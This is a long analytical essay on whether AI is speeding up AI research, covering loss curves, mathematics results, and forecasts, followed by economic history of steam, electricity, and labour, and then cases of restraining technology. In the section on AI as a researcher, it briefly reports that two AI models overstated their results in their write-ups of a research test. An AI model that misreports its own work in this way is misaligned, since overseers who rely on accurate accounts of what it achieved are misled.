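The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in a comment thread called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason step by step using large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Nobody attributed that speed-up to AI assistance, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. Since each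 company sped up once, Anthropic may merely have gained from the same technique a year later, rather than from AI assistance.

Other measurements also show a change in 2024. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it checked. METR tracks "time horizons", the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon of recent models was doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate.

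This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025. It accounts less well for why METR, having seen the redacted evidence, thought that AI had since become the main cause. The public scores cannot show which explanation is right, because either one would make the line about twice as steep.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) infers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that even if AI has only doubled the overall pace, its effect on researchers must be much larger. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment.

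1. AI improves through both more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to provide half the progress. If growth in training compute stays the same and total progress doubles, the algorithms must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't change, the speed-up in research work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or between four and nine times.
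3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is therefore ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to this estimate, but staff reports are weak confirmation. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions, and noted that METR's own past research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

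The second step depends on the supply of chips for experiments, which Anthropic probably did not hold constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling that rate takes about 3.5 times the labour if researchers have the same chips as before, but only twice the labour if they also have twice as many chips. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half when the effect of the extra chips is counted separately.

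Whether to count the added chips separately from the feedback loop depends on the question. If Anthropic added them because AI had made its researchers faster, they are part of the loop too. But this loop can run no faster than the company can buy chips and data centres, so it looks more like Watt and Wilkinson's loop than like software rewriting itself overnight.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining

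OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. A language model first learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's measurements and proposed that AI companies use loss to set shared safety limits.

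*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

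A sevenfold change in loss does not mean a sevenfold change in ability. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the pretraining stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, publishes his own company's loss curve and explains that loss does not capture this kind of gain because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

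The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but two broad capability indexes did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could hide an improvement in prediction. Ord has raised the simpler possibility that the shape of the loss curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

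The record also does not show who made the discoveries. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The results of two years of ordinary human work could therefore have arrived within a few months, helped by chips that OpenAI had accumulated in the meantime, and the timing fits this explanation well. Pachocki himself expects a burst of new training algorithms, with AI contributing, as early as 2027, which suggests he thinks the largest gains from AI's help are still to come. The loss data are good evidence that pretraining has sped up, but much weaker evidence that AI was the cause.

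### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a cleaner test of whether AI can invent, because an open problem has no known answer to copy. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

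The largest batch came from OpenAI in October. The company gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers with results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing and, by their very rough estimate, cost between $100 and $1,000. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a program might find by searching through cases.

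One paper concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where a certain function equals zero. It states that all these zeros, apart from a known set, have a real part of exactly one half. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing region. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

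AI can clearly take part in invention, as no steam pump or lathe could, but this doesn't show that it can invent better AI at the same rate. Solving 9% of problems is excellent when a computer can check each proof and failed attempts cost little. Researchers can't check a training method this way. They have to test it on expensive chips, and a result on a small model may not hold for a large one. If only a few ideas in a hundred are good, testing them all could use up a company's experimental budget.

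The mathematics also does not yet feed directly into the loop. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, knew of no immediate practical uses for the October results. He nevertheless expects that people who understood all the new ideas could do useful things with some of them.

### AI as a researcher

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test of whether AI models can do AI research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability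 to invent one.

In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions whose answers human researchers had found but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both.

These results are compatible with METR's. If agents write the code and run the experiments while people choose the questions and judge the answers, research can go much faster without AI being able to do it alone. The human tasks still limit the gain. A tenfold speed-up like Cotra's is possible only if those tasks used to take no more than a tenth of the time, though even an indispensable task such as choosing a good question may take little time.

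Both experiments, which covered one method and two questions, are too small to show how often AI would succeed across a whole research programme. A company might also accept many failures to get one valuable idea. But the experiments were a more direct test than a general index of the part of the loop that earlier machines lacked. In 2026, AI was much better at engineering than at inventing.

### A sceptical paper and the following year

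At the end of November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed an intelligence explosion or its beginnings. He gave four reasons. No system had kept improving itself for more than a cycle or two. People had made every major advance in the design of AI models. Progress had followed smooth scaling laws with no turning point. And each improvement was costing more, when a real feedback loop should make improvements cheaper.

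The evidence for a smooth curve was poor even then. El Louadi used a scaling law to predict models' losses from the growth in computing power, and plotted these predictions as his "observed" line instead of measured losses. The line would therefore have been smooth however the models performed. OpenAI's actual measurements show slow, steady improvement up to the end of 2025, but they broke from that trend about three months after he wrote.

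His evidence on cost has a similar flaw. He noted that research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But a score out of 100 cannot keep rising by 16 points a year, and by 2025 the best models were already near the top. His broader point about cost has held up better. If Tadepalli is right, a good part of Anthropic's acceleration came from spending on chips.

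El Louadi's first two claims have needed less revision. AI has since made major discoveries in mathematics, but there is no public evidence yet that a model has invented a major AI architecture by itself. People also remained part of the process at Anthropic and OpenAI. Good imagined a machine that designs its own successor, and nobody has reported one. Researchers have instead measured a possible earlier stage, in which AI makes human researchers much faster.

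### Forecasts from the same evidence

Whether that period leads to an explosion depends on whether the speed-up compounds. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. The forecasters who wrote the update now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

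Those who think the feedback loop has started, and will gain speed as models improve, rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. The estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

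Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The gap of thirteen years exaggerates the disagreement, because replacing AI researchers is a much smaller task than automating all work. But Erdil also gives a much lower chance than Kokotajlo does of an intelligence explosion before 2029. His general reasons, set out in 2025, were that AI still lacked many abilities that ordinary jobs require, and that AI research needs computing power and data as well as thought, so even if thought became abundant, shortages of computing power and data would soon hold researchers back. In an interview that year, he and his business partner Tamay Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower did rise enormously, but so did trade, farming, finance and much else that growth depended on.

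Someone with that view would expect roughly a doubling when one input becomes much cheaper and the others do not, whereas the AI Futures Project sees the doubling as an early point on a steepening curve. The two views will soon predict different things. If the gains compound, Anthropic's pace by late 2027 should be well above twice the old one, even if its chip supply grows no faster. If the doubling was a late gain from reasoning training, the pace should level off at about twice the old one. OpenAI's loss should likewise return to a slower decline once the company uses up its backlog of pretraining ideas.

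## How long societies take to change after an invention

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating AI as a normal technology relies on the long delays before steam and electricity changed society. Economic historians have measured both delays and argued about who was harmed by the change before most people benefited.

### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that steam added almost nothing to British productivity before 1830. He multiplied the growth in steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that came from steam engines, then added any savings from cheaper steam power. Between 1800 and 1830 horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but income from the engines was only 0.4% of national income, so steam contributed about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth.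 The contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, when railways accounted for about two-thirds of it.

Early steam engines burned too much coal. For the same power, a Watt engine needed two and a half times as much as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, adopted high pressure early, but textile mills could not do so until a better boiler arrived in the 1840s. One horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870. Until the cost fell, a water wheel was often good enough. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms and most services used hardly any.

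By 1830 steam engines supplied as much power as water wheels, yet they made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital. A technology can overtake its rivals long before its market is big enough to affect national output.

Crafts's method cannot show how Britain would have grown without steam. It also leaves out indirect benefits, such as the larger factories that smoother-running engines made possible. He thought most of these also came after 1850, so counting them would strengthen his conclusion about the delay.

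### Electricity in American factories

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that all the shafts turned from morning to night, no matter how few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, work could stop in the whole building.

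Factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Owners initially replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and shut down one department without stopping the rest.

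The economist Paul David made the slow spread of electric power famous in a 1990 paper. According to the summary in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1900, and only 3% of homes had electric light. David's main explanation was that owners had no reason to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked.

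*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the electric share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital it used. That gap rose to more than 5% a year in the 1920s, widening in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

Motors were one of several causes. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Expensive labour gave owners a strong reason to reorganise. Electricity also became much cheaper from about 1914. With different wages and prices, the delay might have been shorter or longer.

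Computers affected productivity sooner than steam did. By Crafts's figures, they added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, already more than steam ever added in Britain, and about 1.8 points a year between 1996 and 2001.

| Technology | Starting point | Share of mechanical power | Strongest measured effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 21% in 1800, 46% in 1830, 90% in 1870 | 1850–70 | 80 to 100 years |
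| Electric motors, American factories | First factory use, 1883 | Under 5% in 1900, just over 50% in 1919, nearly 80% in 1929 | 1919–29 | About 40 years |
| Computers, United States | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | Not applicable | 1996–2001 | About 25 years |

The delays seem to be getting shorter, and Kishtainy expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did. But the length of each delay depends on the start and end dates chosen. Crafts first put steam's delay at about 80 years, but *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) put it at about a hundred. Both figures fit, because steam's peak began about 80 years after Watt's patent and ended about a hundred years after it. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 would add more than half a century. For AI, the count could start with the research programmes of the 1950s or the release of ChatGPT in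 2022, so readers cannot use the table to date AI's effects.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, says that it usually takes decades to put in place all the new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits that a new technology requires. Firms that use AI need fewer new buildings than firms that adopted electric motors did, but they may need to make as many changes to people's jobs.

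### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor, and Robert Allen later named the period after him. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) reports that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

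Allen argued that the pause in wage growth was part of how industrialisation worked. New machines made capital more valuable, and the return on it rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. In his model, property owners do the saving, and their growing profits paid for the factories and railways that the new techniques required. Wages caught up once Britain had enough of both. Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain and kept food expensive until 1846.

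Better estimates of output have since narrowed the gap. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) also compares wages with two sets of prices. Adjusting wages for the cost of living shows how much a worker could buy, while adjusting them for the prices of everything Britain produced shows how much of the country's output went to workers. The two sets of prices diverged because cotton cloth, much of which Britain exported, fell in price much faster than food and rent.

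| Change between 1780 and 1840 | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +46% | +38% |
| Wages, adjusted for the cost of living | +12% | +21% |
| Wages, adjusted for the prices of British output | Not given | +44% |

On the last measure, wages kept up with output. Crafts therefore found that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen found that it fell to 44%. Profits' share rose in both accounts, but in Crafts's it rose at the expense of landowners. He concluded that growth in the early Industrial Revolution was too slow to make anyone's share worth much. The population was also growing so fast that, under earlier conditions, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820.

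Atkinson (2025) goes further in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, written for the think tank ITIF. He calls the story of a fifty-year wait "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong", and accuses opponents of AI of using it to slow the technology down. His evidence is weaker than it looks. The study he cites on labour's share appears to be the published version of Crafts's paper, which is also the likely source of his figures for slow productivity growth. His source on workers' gains after 1820 dates from 1983, and the later wage estimates that Allen and Crafts both use are much less favourable.

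Crafts's revision changes the account of who gained from growth more than the account of what workers experienced. By his figures, the average worker could buy less than 5% more in 1830 than in 1800, so families went thirty years with little gain, whether the cause was high profits or slow growth.

### The handloom weavers

Averages also hide the people who lost most. Handloom weavers gained from machinery at first, because factories began to spin cheap yarn in the 1780s and merchants needed many more people to weave it. According to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017), the number of cotton weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and in the best years they earned two or three times as much as a labourer. Those wages helped to destroy the trade, because they made power looms worth buying even when the looms were still poor machines.

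| Year | Handloom weavers | Cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 208,000 | 1% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 100% |

Hand weavers' pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. They earned 276 pence a week in 1805 and 75 pence in 1830, as Crafts notes, yet their number in 1832 was only about 5% below its peak. Demand for cloth was growing so fast that merchants still wanted hand weavers, but only at a price that competed with the machines. The power loom was not the only cause of the fall in pay, since it wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820, by which time pay had already more than halved. Weaving was also easy to learn, and the trade was overcrowded after the Napoleonic Wars.

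The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) call the collapse of weavers' wages "incontrovertible", whatever happened to average wages. The collapse helped change the mind of David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* recounts that Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book admitting that machinery could make workers worse off.

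Knowable Magazine also reports that many of the home spinners displaced by machines a generation earlier could take up weaving. In Allen's account, however, the spinners were women and the new weaving jobs went mainly to men. The economy did eventually create better work. Crafts reports that the lower-middle-class share of families rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. But a fifty-year-old weaver was unlikely to become a clerk, so the people harmed by the change often did not benefit from it.

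### From land to labour

Before industrialisation, land supplied nearly everything an economy needed, including food, firewood, wool and fodder for horses, which is why limited land holds back incomes in Kremer's model. Coal loosened this limit. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal burned in England and Wales in 1850 with firewood would have required about one and a half times their combined land area.

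The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson argued in 2025 that much of the faster growth of the Industrial Revolution came from this declining dependence on land, not from faster improvement in techniques. Rents are good evidence for their view. If land had remained as necessary as before, rents should have risen sharply as many more people and machines used the same land. In Allen's data they rose only slowly, and landowners' share of national income fell from 22% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

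Coal began to free the economy from land well before the steam engine transformed transport and industry, because people burned it for heat long before they used it for power. In 1700 it already supplied about half of the energy in England and Wales, mostly in homes and in trades such as brewing and glassmaking. Coal's early importance is consistent with Crafts's finding that steam mattered little before 1830.

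Labour now limits growth much as land once did, and Davidson's argument for explosive growth depends on AI removing that limit. That would require AI to become a large part of the economy and its suppliers to need few workers. They still need many, including chip engineers and the electricians who wire data centres. Researchers could estimate what share of AI's cost goes on wages at each stage of supply, and whether that share is falling, but nobody has yet published a thorough estimate. Labour's share of American income has not fallen much in the 2020s, so there is no clear sign yet that AI is removing the limit.

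Labour may be harder for AI to replace than land was for coal. Land had a few main uses, while people do thousands of different jobs, and customers may always prefer a person for some of them. The social effects would also be much larger, because most people today live mainly on their wages. Landowners were a small, wealthy group whose rents did not collapse, and they had enough power in Parliament to protect their income with the Corn Laws for thirty years.

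### AI adoption in 2026

American firms are adopting AI quickly. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% did by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure, so the two series cannot be joined. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share under the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

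If the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, it will reach half by about the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took 36 years to provide half of factory power. This comparison overstates how fast AI is spreading, because a firm counts as a user if one employee asked a chatbot one question, whereas the figures for motors measure the share of power they provided.

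Other surveys find even wider use of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will take decades to reach most firms.

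Figures on AI use fit slow diffusion much better. The executives in that survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

The effects have been smaller still. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Many firms may have added AI without reorganising their work, as the Connecticut mill used a new motor to turn its old shafts. But profit is an imperfect measure, because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers, as it did with cotton cloth.

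The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That would be slightly more than steam added at its peak and about a quarter of what computers added in the late 1990s.

Employment has barely changed. In the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. The weavers' history suggests that job losses could still follow, since Lancashire merchants employed a record number of weavers in 1820, before the trade declined.

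Call centres are an early test of how quickly AI changes employment, because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023, after more than a decade of growth. Handloom weaving took twelve years to lose a similar share of its workers. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centre jobs found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry association says the country's contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Both reports can be true if companies are still moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones, or if the Philippine growth came from services other than answering calls. The global fall began in rich countries, which fits the first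 explanation, so AI may account for only part of the fall.

If change came faster, daily use of AI would overtake occasional use within a year or two, and the share of companies reporting higher profits or lower costs would rise along with adoption. Productivity growth would speed up in most industries at once, as it did in the 1920s, and not only in software. Pay and hiring would weaken in the most exposed occupations before total employment fell. If AI were allowing the economy to grow without more labour, national output would grow faster while the share going to wages fell. Call centres could provide one of the clearest signals. If their employment fell in the Philippines as well as in rich countries while customers made as many enquiries as before, the loss could not be explained by companies moving jobs to cheaper workers.

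## Whether a technology under way can be stopped or steered

Several attempts to restrain a technology have had lasting success, which would be impossible if technology were fully autonomous. These successes don't show that people can restrain any technology they like. Four conditions help to explain why some attempts worked: how much people gave up by going without the technology, how many parties had to agree, how easily they could check on one another, and whether something else could do the same job.

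Ellul described technique as autonomous, yet he also called for rebellion against it. Winner (2024), in *Effective Resistance to Technology*, finds no practical plan for this rebellion in Ellul's books. Ellul never recommends abandoning a particular device or building a different one, and he offers Christian hope instead of a plan. Winner is right about the books, but Ellul was more practical in life. In the 1970s he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau campaigned against a government plan to develop the coast of Aquitaine for mass tourism. Ellul evidently thought people could fight a particular project, even if they could not escape technique as a whole.

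Winner gives an example of resistance from his home town of San Luis Obispo, California. In the 1770s indigenous people set fire to the straw roofs of the Spanish mission there. The priests rebuilt the roofs in clay tile, so the attack changed the design only by making the mission harder to burn.

### The Luddites

The Luddites began breaking machines near Nottingham in March 1811. The knitters among them accepted the stocking frame, which their trade had used for two centuries. They objected to employers who knitted wide cloth and cut it into cheap stockings that soon fell apart, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and paid below the customary rates. They often broke these employers' frames and left their neighbours' alone.

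In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, opposed the finishing machines themselves. They petitioned Parliament to enforce a 1551 act banning one of these machines, the gig mill, but Parliament repealed the act in 1809. According to the historian E. P. Thompson, the croppers' side had also suggested introducing the machines gradually, or taxing machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard to support those who lost their work.

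Parliament responded in 1812 by making frame-breaking punishable by death, and about 12,000 soldiers occupied the troubled districts. That April a mill owner with a few soldiers and workmen drove off some 150 attackers at Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, and in January 1813 seventeen men were hanged after trials before a special court at York. The knitters also sought a law to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected the bill. In 1816, in one of the last large attacks, men destroyed more than fifty lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough, and he moved his business to Devon. The number of gig mills in Yorkshire reportedly rose from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817, by which time about a third of the croppers had no work.

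Competition made it harder for the Luddites to stop the machines, because a mill owner who kept using hand shears had higher costs than his rivals. But Parliament also chose to repeal a law against one of the machines, at a time when very few workers could vote and trade unions were illegal. The tax the croppers proposed would have applied to every owner, so competition within Britain was no obstacle to it.

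### A warning that helped to start a race

On 2 August 1939, a month before war began in Europe, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written. It warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Zachary's essay in Technology and Society treats the letter as the model for later warnings about technology. The letter helped to start a race for the bomb because the only defence seemed to be to build one first.

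The letter Einstein signed had little immediate effect. The US government set up a committee and spent $6,000 on materials, but the full programme began only in 1942, after British scientists had calculated that a bomb was feasible. By then the German army no longer expected a bomb in time to affect the war, but the Americans did not learn how little Germany had achieved until late 1944. They continued the programme and used the bomb against Japan, and Einstein deeply regretted signing the letter.

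Szilard had first tried restraint, asking physicists in several countries early in 1939 to keep their results on uranium secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed. In 1940 American physicists did agree to withhold their papers. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov then noticed that the leading names had vanished from the journals, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet programme.

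### Cases in which restraint held

Opponents of nuclear power did best where other sources of electricity were plentiful. In November 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to open a nuclear power station that was already complete, and it has never run. American utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, because of rising costs and slower growth in demand as well as protest. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. France, which had little oil, gas or coal, built dozens of reactors. In 2022 California's legislators, worried about power shortages, voted to keep the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant open past its planned closing date.

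The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, and from 1973 the government banned civil aircraft from flying over land faster than sound. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, but only fourteen entered airline service, and the last flew in 2003. Ordinary jets were slower but far cheaper to run, so America lost little by giving up. In 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban.

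Ellul could say that both cases fit his theory, which predicts that people drop inefficient methods. Reactors were often expensive, and Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than its rivals. Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is a better test because it was very useful. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. The riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them from 1979 as the danger seemed smaller. By 1982, human insulin made by bacteria was on sale.

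The scientists at Asilomar steered the research without stopping it. They were a small community with a few main funders, and a delay of months did little harm to anyone if rivals waited too.

Human cloning counts more directly against Ellul's claim that surgeons perform an operation once it becomes possible. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries have banned cloning babies, and there is no confirmed case of anyone doing it. The technique also fails often (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts), and most people who want children have other ways to have them. Such a ban can survive being broken. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a court sent him to prison, and other countries saw no advantage in copying him.

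| Technology | Cost of going without | Who had to agree | Ease of checking | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth-finishing machines | High for any one owner | Parliament, or hundreds of owners | High | Hand shears, at higher cost | Spread |
| Atomic bomb | Possible defeat in war | A few governments | Very low | None | Built |
| Nuclear power | Low where other energy was plentiful | One country at a time | High | Other power stations | Stopped in some countries |
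| Supersonic airliners | Low | A few governments | High | Ordinary jets | Out of service since 2003 |
| Recombinant DNA | Low for a short delay | A small research community | Fairly high | Safer experiments | Resumed under rules |
| Human cloning | Low | Dozens of governments | Low | Fertility treatment, adoption | No confirmed case |

The results best fit the explanation that a technology is harder to stop the more people lose by going without it. The number of parties involved explains them less well, since the bomb was built even though there were few, and the ban on cloning has held among many. But these are famous cases, and technologies that people gave up early tend to be forgotten, so the record may understate how often restraint works.

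### AI companies that slow themselves down

AI in 2026 is hard to give up for the same reason as the bomb, because companies and governments expect whoever leads to gain a large advantage. It also has no close substitute as a general tool. The small number of parties favours restraint, since a handful of companies in two countries build the most advanced models. Outsiders could only partly check compliance, because a large data centre is impossible to hide but nobody can tell from outside what its chips are training.

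On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

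The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay will change little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, so the next model can start later but with better methods.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a take-off would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Dario Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that researchers lose little because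 they carry on with the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that began his campaign.

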